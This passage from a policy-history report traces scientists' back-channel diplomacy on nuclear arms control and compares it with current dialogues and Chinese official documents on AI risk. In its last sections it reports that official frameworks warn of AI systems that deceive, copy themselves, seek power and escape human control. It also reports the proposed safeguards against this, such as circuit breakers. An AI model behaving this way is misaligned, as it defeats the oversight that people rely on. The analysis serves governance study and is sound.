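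Jack Ruina, an American weapons specialist, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, which opened on 27 January 1964. By then the Soviet Union had already begun to build a defence around Moscow. But William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had made a similar proposal to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, over lunch on 16 January. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021), Foster said that both countries could give up large ABM systems and estimated that one would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

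Officials and unofficial experts were often in contact. Foster had known for years about the Pugwash scientists' contacts with Moscow, because Szilard had given him copies of letters exchanged with Topchiev and Khrushchev (Szilard, 1960).

Discussion continued in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which had grown out of Szilard's proposal. Doty chaired the American side, and from the mid-1960s Mikhail Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet side. Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and also headed the Soviet Pugwash committee. Richard Garwin, an American physicist in the group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it sometimes met in the academy's headquarters.

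The Soviet government still favoured missile defence in June 1967, when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued there that a Soviet missile defence would force the United States to build more offensive missiles. American scientists had been making the same argument to their Soviet colleagues for more than three years. Kosygin rejected it because he saw no sense in giving up weapons that protected people while keeping those that killed them.

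The Doty–Millionshchikov group met again from 28 to 30 December 1967. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that it discussed strategic weapons, the planned nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Vietnam War and US–Soviet relations. The participants were well placed to pass on what they heard. The American side included Wiesner, Ruina and Kissinger, who was then a White House consultant and became President Nixon's national security adviser just over a year later. The Soviet side included Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, and Aleksandr Shchukin, a weapons scientist who later joined the Soviet delegation to the arms control talks.

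In mid-1968 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate about offensive and defensive missiles. Formal talks began in November 1969, and Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to stop an attack by more than a thousand missiles. Both governments could use satellites to verify compliance, because missile defences need large radars and launch sites that take years to build.

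The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, to the regret of Russia, China and several American allies. Even a binding commitment can end if the domestic politics behind it change, and a paper from Pugwash (2002) attributes the withdrawal partly to a small but powerful group of missile defence supporters in Congress.

### How much did the scientists contribute to the ABM treaty?

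Participants and several scholars believe that American scientists persuaded their Soviet colleagues, who then persuaded their government. The physicist Frank von Hippel makes this claim in *Arms Control Physics* and names Artsimovich and Millionshchikov as the two who helped persuade the Soviet government. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied the subject in *Unarmed Forces*, also concluded that Pugwash scientists had a significant influence on Soviet policy. He has argued that the centralised Soviet system made this easier, because a scientist who could reach a few leaders did not need to win over a legislature or the public.

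Some Soviet scientists later confirmed the American account. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that a committee of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s and recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists. But the committee was writing more than a decade after the events. It also had a reason to stress how much Soviet scientists had learned from the Americans, because it wanted American scientists to oppose the new missile defence programme that President Reagan had recently announced.

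Adler gives a different account of the idea's origin. He argues that American strategists developed the theory of arms control at home, the US government chose it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Foster's lunch with Dobrynin fits this account well. If Adler is right, Pugwash was one of several channels for an American idea, although scientists may have explained it more convincingly than diplomats could.

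Rani examines the claim of influence in more detail in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of the treaty. Rani thinks that Pugwash probably made a significant contribution, but finds only weak evidence that it changed the Soviet government's view. Rani considers it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits whether or not scientists had convinced them that defences were destabilising.

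Soviet leaders also had other reasons to agree to a treaty. In September 1967, three months after Glassboro, the United States announced that it would build its own missile defence. They then faced a race against a richer country with better electronics. A treaty would stop the American system while the Soviet Union gave up little, because its own system protected only the area around Moscow. Soviet leaders could want such a treaty without believing that all missile defences are dangerous.

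The timing fits either explanation, because Soviet policy changed after both the December 1967 meeting and the American announcement. The Doty–Millionshchikov group provides a clear route from scientists to decision-makers, and its members' later careers make that route more credible than most. But the case lacks a document like Khrushchev's letter, in which a Soviet leader explains where he got the idea. Records of the Soviet leadership's discussions of missile defence between 1967 and 1969 could show whether the leaders used the scientists' argument or were mainly worried about the American system.

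Historians who have worked in the archives tend to be cautious about Pugwash's influence. Kraft and Sachse point out that this influence is especially hard to trace because so many exchanges took place in private conversations that nobody wrote down. They suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long the organisation has lasted. Its survival would show that participants and governments found it useful, but a government can use a meeting for propaganda or to gather information without taking any advice from it. Kubbig (1998), who used sources that earlier scholars had not examined systematically, found that Pugwash was an important forum for communication but had clear limits.

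The organisation's own claims also need checking. Participants, including Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who was secretary-general until 1973, wrote many of the early accounts of Pugwash's success. Pugwash (1964) said in a newsletter that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1962. As examples, it cited discussions in Cambridge in 1962, only weeks before the proposal, and in Dubrovnik in 1963, after the proposal had been made.

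### Pugwash and IDAIS compared

| Feature | Pugwash, 1957–1972 | IDAIS, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Committee of scientists sent invitations; the party approved Soviet delegates | Scientists and organisers send invitations; official approval of Chinese participants is unclear |
| Secrecy | Private discussions, with general public statements | Private discussions, with detailed statements and lists of signatories |
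| Reporting to leaders | Written Soviet reports; American scientists used personal contacts | Presentations to Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai |
| Technical agreement | Shared physics; disputes over inspections and missile defence | Shared red lines; disputes over how to measure dangerous abilities |
| Ability to verify | Fallout sampling, seismic instruments and satellites | Methods still at the research stage |
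| Private companies | Small role in the talks; governments controlled the weapons | Companies build the systems, and some executives sign statements |

The Soviet case shows how little outsiders may know at the time about how delegates are selected. Western participants suspected that Moscow briefed its delegates, but historians gained access to the twelve pages of instructions only decades later. The absence of similar documents from China therefore does not prove that IDAIS participants attend without instructions. The statements they have signed are more informative. Soviet delegates had orders to promote their government's foreign policy, whereas Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have endorsed limits on open-weight models even though such limits could hurt Chinese industry. They appear to have more freedom than Topchiev did, at least on technical subjects.

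IDAIS is more open about its conclusions than Pugwash was. Pugwash also issued public statements, but its most useful exchanges took place in small groups such as Doty and Millionshchikov's, where members could explore a position without defending it in public. IDAIS's detailed statements make it easier to check whether a government later adopted one of its ideas.

Pugwash and IDAIS have both had direct access to communist officials, but Pugwash's access is better documented. Topchiev's reports show which ideas he passed on and how he described them. IDAIS has not said what Chinese officials asked or wrote down at its presentations. On the American side, Wiesner went from Pugwash meetings to a White House post, but no American IDAIS signatory is known to have made a similar move.

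Nuclear scientists disagreed about missile defence and about how many inspections a test ban needed. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who had both worked on the first atomic bomb, opposed each other on both questions. Evangelista objects to calling Pugwash an epistemic community partly because experts of equal standing took opposite sides. But nuclear experts agreed on what a bomb could do and could measure its effects, whereas AI researchers have no comparable agreement about AI's worst dangers.

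Verification is a greater obstacle for AI. The 1963 and 1972 treaties covered activities that each side could observe without entering the other's territory. Governments left out underground tests, which they could not observe this way. A data centre that trains a dangerous model can look the same from space as one that runs ordinary software, and a finished model can be copied onto portable drives. No method of checking AI systems has yet gained the acceptance that satellites had by 1972. The hardware checks suggested in Venice would resemble the black boxes of 1962 and could raise the same questions about who installs the devices and who reads the records.

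The largest difference from the nuclear case is that private companies own the most advanced AI models. Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop nuclear tests by giving orders to institutions they controlled, but an agreement between governments on AI would work only if each could make its own developers comply. Companies also hold much of the knowledge such an agreement would require, including unpublished results of safety tests. Their participation in IDAIS gives the scientists better information and a chance to persuade the people who build the systems. But it also brings in people whose employers would lose money if the proposals became law, which was seldom a problem for the physicists at Pugwash.

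## Nuclear talks between national academies, with the Soviet Union and with China

In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences founded the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to talk with Soviet scientists about nuclear weapons. In 1988 CISAC began similar talks in China. Unlike Pugwash, which scientists attended as individuals, CISAC's talks connected institutions that could report to their own governments. Soviet academicians also helped American scientists take measurements near a nuclear test site in 1986 and beside an actual warhead in 1989.

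### CISAC and the Soviet Academy

The Communist Party supervised the Soviet side from the start. On 16 December 1980 the Central Committee Secretariat approved a preliminary meeting in Moscow and told the Soviet Academy of Sciences to propose delegates and their instructions, according to a top-secret minute in Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). The two groups began meeting in June 1981, Physics Today reports. They met twice a year, their Soviet chairman recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997).

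CISAC's meetings were private and produced no communiqués or joint statements, but the Americans told their government what they planned and what they discussed. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) takes this description from Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who chaired CISAC until 1993. Many members had worked on weapons or in government. The members in 1988 included Richard Garwin, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, and Lew Allen, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force.

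This privacy makes CISAC's influence hard to trace. In early 1983, for example, the two groups discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, according to Physics Today. The Soviet Union stopped testing such weapons that year, as Velikhov said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov* (1986). The talks may have contributed to the decision, but the timing is only weak evidence that they did.

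### Velikhov's access to Gorbachev

Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet group from 1982, was a physicist with several connections to Soviet leaders. He directed the Soviet fusion programme, became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy in 1978, and advised the Central Committee on advanced weapons. He had also been friends with Mikhail Gorbachev since their student days, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). In 1984 he accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising party official, to meetings in London. By 1989 he was one of Gorbachev's personal advisers, Physics Today reported.

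Velikhov's technical work prepared him for the Soviet debate about President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan announced in March 1983 to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Around 1980 he had taken part in a Communist Party review that rejected a Soviet proposal to put missile interceptors into orbit as too expensive and too vulnerable. After Reagan's speech, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists that studied how well such defences would work and whether they would tempt either side to strike first.

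Velikhov's public statements may not have matched his private advice. The Soviet government would not make deep cuts in its nuclear arsenal unless the United States continued to observe limits on missile defence. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Velikhov urged Gorbachev to drop this condition. In February 1987 the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov made the same case at a forum in Moscow. Yet Sakharov recalled in Time's *Of Arms and Reforms* that Velikhov had argued at length against some of his ideas there. Velikhov may have been objecting to other points, but if he was defending a policy he opposed in private, foreigners in the audience would have misjudged his advice to Gorbachev.

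### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, whatever the United States did. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and American opponents of a complete ban argued that nobody could verify compliance. That October Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government would let foreigners install seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

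Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already campaigning for monitoring stations at both countries' test sites. On 28 May 1986 Velikhov, for the Soviet Academy, and NRDC's chairman, Bill DeWind, signed an agreement that let each side set up three stations near the other's main test site. The US government was not a party. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to collect data for better estimates of the size of explosions.

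Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that American researchers from three universities established the first station on 9 July. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the project met strong opposition in the Politburo, but by then the seismologists were already working less than 200 kilometres from the test site. One American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times (*UC San Diego Seismologists*) that the Soviets probably had more than scientific reasons for agreeing, but that the experiments could still be valuable.

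The stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record at first, because the moratorium was in force. They measured ground vibrations and showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported that such data would help monitor compliance with a future treaty. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region to check the stations' sensitivity.

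Data about the rock matter because seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its waves. Suppose an explosion's seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in its energy, and the rock at a Soviet site absorbs less wave energy than the rock in Nevada, which adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who assumes the two sites are alike would overestimate the explosion's energy by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 100-kiloton test would look like a 250-kiloton one, well above the 150-kiloton limit that both countries observed at the time. Measurements near the site can correct this error and prevent a false accusation.

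The project showed that foreign scientists could run sensitive instruments near a closed Soviet site and bring back usable data. It did not settle how small a test would have to be for a government to hide it. A government might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and three stations around a known test site would not cover the rest of the Soviet Union.

The project cannot have caused the Soviet moratorium, which began more than nine months before the agreement. Its effect on American politicians is clearer. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram in the House of Representatives, which then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union continued its moratorium. The measure did not become law. The United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

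In 1992 Congress ordered American tests to end by October 1996 if other countries also stopped. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the seismic project with reviving support for a ban in Congress, but von Hippel and Cochran had helped to organise it and so had good reason to value it. The project probably weakened one argument against a ban, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by the time Congress acted, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for testing.

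### The warhead in the Black Sea

Velikhov and NRDC organised a more sensitive demonstration in 1989. The two governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships, and the US Navy refused to say which of its ships had nuclear weapons. On 5 July American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta, and placed a radiation detector on a tube containing a nuclear-armed missile. Yuli Khariton, who had led the development of the Soviet atomic bomb, had objected to letting them near the missile.

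Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays with characteristic energies, so a detector that measures those energies precisely can identify the material. The instrument detected uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the scientists calculated that it could probably have identified them from about four metres away. The measurements did not reveal the warhead's detailed design. Detectors on passing Soviet helicopters also measured neutrons from the plutonium.

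The conditions were favourable because the scientists knew where the warhead was and the launcher stood above the deck without shielding. The result therefore did not show that inspectors could find a warhead hidden deep inside a ship. Distance is an even greater problem in space. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) mentions the experiment in discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up contained a warhead.

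Technical success did not settle the policy dispute either. The 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons set no verified limits on missiles like the *Slava*'s, and the two governments exchanged political declarations about them instead.

Field demonstrations provide evidence that a joint statement cannot. Scientists need nothing from their governments to sign a statement that verification is possible, but a demonstration requires a government to admit foreigners to a secret site, often against the wishes of its own officials, and produces measurements that other people can check. It can also embarrass the host government. In 1987 Velikhov and NRDC took American visitors to a radar station under construction in Siberia. The 1972 missile defence treaty required such stations to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, and the visitors could see that this one did not meet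 that requirement. The Soviet government later began to dismantle it.

The main weakness of such visits is that the host decides what foreigners see. A Chinese or American company would have the same control if it let researchers from the other country test a method for verifying how it trains AI models. But a failed test would at least expose problems that a statement can leave out.

### How Chinese scientists returned to nuclear talks

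Zhou Peiyuan, the physicist who represented China at the early Pugwash conferences, had an American doctorate and could talk easily with Western colleagues. He also worked within a plan made by the Chinese Communist Party. Senior party officials helped choose the country's participants, shape their message and set their objectives, according to *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, an article based on Chinese archives. One objective was to win over sympathetic foreign scientists. Another was to show solidarity with the Soviet Union, which made less sense as the alliance broke down around 1960. China withdrew from the conferences that year.

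China was also developing its own bomb and saw arms control as an attempt to stop it. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised the bomb project, to assess the new treaty banning atmospheric tests. Zhu called his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done most of the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet tested at all. China carried out its first test in 1964.

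Personal contacts revived after President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Two years later Zhou Peiyuan met Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, whom he knew from Pugwash. After China rejoined Pugwash in 1985, its military experts also took part. Pugwash's *Pan Zhenqiang* (2013) profiles one of them, a retired major general.

CISAC needed scientists who worked on China's weapons, but it first approached the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which replied that, as a civilian body, it was not a suitable partner. Panofsky had an advantage because he was advising the Chinese government on a particle accelerator in Beijing. His friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, also knew Zhu. The Chinese Academy eventually arranged a meeting on 23 May 1988. Panofsky met about 30 people there, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and described the guest list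 in his diary as "somewhat frightening".

The Chinese participants asked who paid for CISAC and whether its advice affected government decisions. Panofsky replied that private foundations funded it and that he could not be certain whether the advice had any effect. He openly criticised American nuclear doctrine, but no Chinese participant directly questioned Chinese policy. One Chinese participant warned him that scientists who took government money for the talks would not be speaking independently. Panofsky answered that he understood the difference and still considered informal talks worthwhile.

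Zhu, who could decide whether the talks continued, stayed away. Lee arranged a lunch for him and Panofsky the next day, and Zhu promised to do his best. After Zhu died in 2011, his colleague Hu Side revealed how closely the military had controlled the dialogue. Zhu had obtained permission from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. During the first formal meeting with CISAC, in October 1988, the Chinese delegates reported to him every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

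The suppression of the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 interrupted the exchange. It resumed in California in October 1991, the year Zhu became chairman of the new Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The group first operated under the defence science commission where he was a senior official, and later under a nominally non-governmental peace association. All its members were government employees, so they were much closer to the state than IDAIS's Chinese signatories, and closer to the decisions CISAC hoped to influence.

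### Did the contacts lead China to sign the test ban?

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Garwin later counted the signature among the important achievements of CISAC's talks with the Chinese group. Wang is more cautious, writing that the dialogue may have helped persuade the authorities and that Chinese archives remain largely closed.

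The talks came early enough to have influenced the negotiations, and some people could have carried ideas from one to the other. Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant, attended the 1988 meetings and later negotiated for China, according to Zou's *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999). Li Bin took part in talks with an NRDC delegation in 1993 and joined the Chinese negotiators in 1996, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*.

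The 1993 talks also provide a rare record of what China's weapons scientists wanted. Six Americans, including Garwin and Cochran, met about 25 Chinese experts in Beijing that June. NRDC's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) summarises the Chinese arguments:

- The United States had carried out about 1,000 tests and China 38, so the Americans should stop first and should not set the timetable alone.
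- A ban would preserve the American and Russian lead unless it formed part of a move towards eliminating nuclear weapons.
- China needed "only a few" more tests to finish developing explosives that were less likely to go off in an accident.
- China might stop by September 1996 if every nuclear power promised at least not to use nuclear weapons first.

Four months later, on 5 October, China declared that it would work to conclude a treaty no later than 1996. The June discussion had included a similar date, but China's date may not have come from the visitors, because American law already set a similar deadline and the Chinese experts knew about it. China also signed the treaty without the promise on first use that its experts had requested, which the United States never made.

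In 1986, two years before they met CISAC, Zhu and his colleagues began to expect a complete test ban. They persuaded the government that year to speed up underground testing so that China could finish its work before a ban. They obtained a second accelerated series of tests after the American proposal of 1992. The last test took place on 29 July 1996, and within hours the government announced that it would stop testing. Contacts with Americans may have helped the scientists judge how much time they had left. If so, the contacts influenced China's testing, but not in the way CISAC wanted.

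Outside pressure is a more direct explanation for China's decision to sign. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, write that Japan suspended grants to China after a nuclear test in May 1995, and that China's Central Asian neighbours protested about pollution. After France finished testing in January 1996, only China was still testing. They conclude that China signed largely to protect its international image, despite deep reservations among its military scientists. If so, the scientists CISAC had spent years talking to were among the most reluctant to sign.

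China's rhetoric also made refusal awkward. It had long called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, and in the negotiations it wanted to ban even the smallest nuclear explosions. When the United States accepted such a ban in 1995, China had to welcome the decision publicly, according to the Acronym Institute. *Coercive Engagement* calls this "rhetorical entrapment", meaning that other countries held China to commitments it had already made in public.

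### Learning or adaptation

In a January 1996 article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished between learning and adaptation in Chinese arms control policy. Learning is a real change of belief, as it would be if leaders came to think that a test ban makes China safer. Adaptation is a change of tactics, in which leaders keep the same goals but cooperate because refusing now has worse consequences. Johnston considered adaptation the better explanation for most of China's policy up to that time.

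The testing schedule supports him, because a government that had come to see further tests as dangerous would have had little reason to hurry through two series of them. China's official explanation also fits adaptation, since none of the reasons it gives required a new belief about nuclear testing. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report that Zou wrote after the treaty, says that China wanted to follow the international trend, that it needed a peaceful environment for economic development, and that the treaty suited its long-standing support for disarmament.

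There is some evidence of learning among the scientists. At the 1991 meeting in California, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. In a paper the next year, he and a co-author warned that new weapons usually start a new round of the arms race. These views differ greatly from those in his 1963 report on the "scam". But China had always said that it would never use nuclear weapons first, so he could play down their military value without departing from official policy.

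Nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, provide a clearer test of CISAC's influence. China wanted the right to carry them out, and CISAC's members argued that American and Soviet attempts had failed. Panofsky believed that these discussions helped lead China to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had defended such explosions against Panofsky, changed his mind, but said he did so because of radioactive pollution, not Panofsky's arguments. Chinese negotiators continued to seek an exception for civilian explosions in the test-ban talks until 1996, so CISAC had evidently not persuaded the government in 1992.

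Johnston later identified three ways that contact with foreigners can change a government's behaviour. Officials may copy what others do, seek approval and avoid criticism, or be persuaded. Johnston's *Social States* concludes that growing contact led Chinese officials to accept more restrictive commitments. The test ban best fits the desire for approval. That would mean Chinese officials were doing more than weighing the effect on Japanese aid, but had not changed their beliefs.

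CISAC's influence on Chinese institutions is easier to document than its influence on the treaty. In September 1990, Zhu held a meeting on expanding the staff who studied arms control, probably to prepare for the California talks. He also established the physics of arms control as a field and had students trained in it. American foundations paid for some Chinese specialists to study the subject, and several later rose through the bureaucracy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today*. These people gave China the expertise to negotiate a treaty and had a professional interest in one, even if other considerations decided whether China signed.

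### The nuclear glossary

Twenty years after their first meeting, CISAC and the Chinese group published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, meant to remove misunderstandings from diplomacy and technical cooperation. "Assassin's mace" was among the hardest entries, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009). The Chinese expression refers to a weapon that could give a weaker side a sudden advantage over a stronger one, which a literal translation does not convey.

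The glossary is modest, but its influence on official work is unusually clear. The National Academies report that it led the governments of China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France to produce their own glossary, which they presented at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015. Definitions were probably easier to adopt than limits on weapons, because no government had to give anything up.

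A separate unofficial nuclear dialogue with Chinese experts had less success. An agency of the US Defense Department spent about $5 million on it over 15 years. The agency withdrew its support in 2019 because fewer Chinese experts were taking part and China still would not agree to official talks, according to CGSR (2020), a research centre at an American weapons laboratory.

CISAC has since begun an English–Chinese glossary of cybersecurity terms, which the National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* lists as in progress. Its compilers will have to deal with the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

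## Changes in Chinese official documents on AI risk

In 2017 the Chinese government wrote about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. By September 2026 a national standards committee was warning that AI had begun to improve itself and might escape human control. Senior scientists contributed to this change, mostly as advisers within China. The evidence that IDAIS statements contributed is weaker. No official document yet gives developers an enforceable duty to prevent loss of control.

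| Document | Issuer | Legal force | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | State Council | Directs ministries and local governments | "Safe, reliable and controllable" |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | Expert committee of the science ministry | None | AI "always under human control" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping | None | AI "always remains under human control" |
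| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | China and 28 other parties | None | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Communist Party Central Committee | Instructs party and state bodies | "Oversight systems" for AI safety |
| Safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | Standards committee TC260 | None | Future AI might copy itself and seek power |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party leadership | None | "Unprecedented" risks |
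| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and a computer emergency centre | None | "Preventing loss of control" |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Central government | Guides ministries and local governments | "Trigger-based regulation" |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 | None | AI's "self-accelerating" trend |

### The 2017 plan and Gao's lecture to the Politburo

Academicians did much of the preparatory work for the 2017 plan. Yunhe Pan, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, led the academy's study of what he called "AI 2.0". He later chaired the 27-member committee that advises the science ministry on AI. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation followed. At the time, Chinese leaders thought of AI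 as a set of separate applications, such as speech recognition and factory automation.

The plan's promise to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" became a slogan. Sheehan (2024) argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that party leaders who used it were thinking of national security and China's own control over the technology. Officials had been repeating the phrase for eight years when it appeared in a 2025 essay on national security, so its use there is poor evidence of a new concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, however, takes the phrase's use in the essay as a sign of concern about loss of control.

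Gao lectured the Politburo on AI at a collective study session in October 2018. At these sessions, an expert addresses the party's two dozen or so top leaders, and Xi then gives a speech. The official summaries report Xi's remarks but not the expert's. In 2018 Xi repeated the slogan from the plan, which doesn't reveal whether Gao had mentioned the dangers of AGI. Gao's paper on those dangers appeared three years later.

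Outsiders know even less about what other scientists have told the leadership. Interviewed by Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan described Yao as one of the computer scientists officials listen to most. But Sheehan had not seen Yao's name in any Politburo study session, and said outsiders could only infer whether Yao's warnings reached the top leadership.

### Gao's paper and the ethical norms of 2021

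In 2021 Gao and six co-authors, including Tiejun Huang, published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway self-improvement that could put AGI beyond human control.

The paper traced the danger to three sources: models whose reasoning nobody can follow, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that people cannot control. Its proposed remedies included interpretable models, strict limits on a system's basic values, and international cooperation. Western researchers had made similar arguments before. Sheehan thinks the paper was notable mainly because Gao had influence in both science and politics.

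That September, Xue's expert committee at the science ministry issued its ethical norms, including the one about human control. Here the advisers wrote the official text themselves rather than only influencing it. They may not have taken the idea from Gao, since researchers at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, had already listed "human control" among 23 principles for AI.

The norms, which recorded the scientists' concern, were soft law issued by the science ministry alone, and that ministry was losing influence over AI. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, became the dominant force in AI regulation in the early 2020s. Sheehan told Colville that before ChatGPT, only the science ministry had referred to safety problems such as loss of control.

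### From Xi's initiative to the Third Plenum

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day the first IDAIS meeting opened at Ditchley Park. The participants had not yet published their statement, so it cannot have been the source of the initiative's call for human control. The 2021 norms are a much more likely source. It is unclear which experts advised on the initiative.

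Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration's reference to catastrophic harm was strong language for the Chinese government, but the text came from a negotiation among many countries. China's representative was Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who is an academician and former AI researcher. The organisers of IDAIS released their statement the day before the summit, too late to have much effect on a text diplomats had already been negotiating.

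*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is less well known but a better test of influence. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, published it on 29 February 2024. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

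These dangers correspond to four of the five red lines that IDAIS participants agreed on in Beijing less than two weeks later. Because TC260 published its list first, similar ideas in later Chinese official documents did not necessarily come from IDAIS. The two groups may have drawn on the same international discussions, or some of the same people may have advised both.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, called for oversight of AI safety. Sheehan reports that official commentaries gave mixed signals about what the leaders feared. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A later article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

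The party began drafting the decision in late 2023, and IDAIS participants met senior officials in March 2024, so the timing allows for some influence. But the passage on AI is a single clause, with no phrase distinctive enough to trace to the participants.

### The first safety framework

TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese framework to spell out how people might lose control of AI. The framework explicitly leaves open the possibility that a future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

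Parts of this scenario match earlier scientific texts. The IDAIS red lines of March 2024 covered systems that copy themselves or seek power. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang wrote with Western colleagues, described systems that acquire money and copy themselves across computer networks. Self-awareness appears in neither the red lines nor that paper's scenario, but Gao and his co-authors wrote in 2021 about a machine consciousness beyond human control. The drafters therefore probably drew on several sources, including Chinese ones that predate IDAIS.

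### The 2025 study session and Framework 2.0

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Nanning Zheng of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the lecture. Like Gao, he had not signed any of the IDAIS statements. Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

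Xi's language resembles the emergency preparedness proposals that IDAIS participants had made in Venice seven months earlier, but he was probably applying the party's usual vocabulary for disasters to a new subject. Two months before the Venice meeting, the Third Plenum decision had called for monitoring and early warning of biological dangers in the same passage that mentioned AI. The official summary of Xi's speech contained none of the more distinctive Venice proposals, such as tripwires or safety cases.

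Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added that AI might suddenly "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. It also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" that would stop a system in an extreme situation.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the official document's acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Experts from many organisations therefore had a chance to influence the text, but the list doesn't show who proposed which passage.

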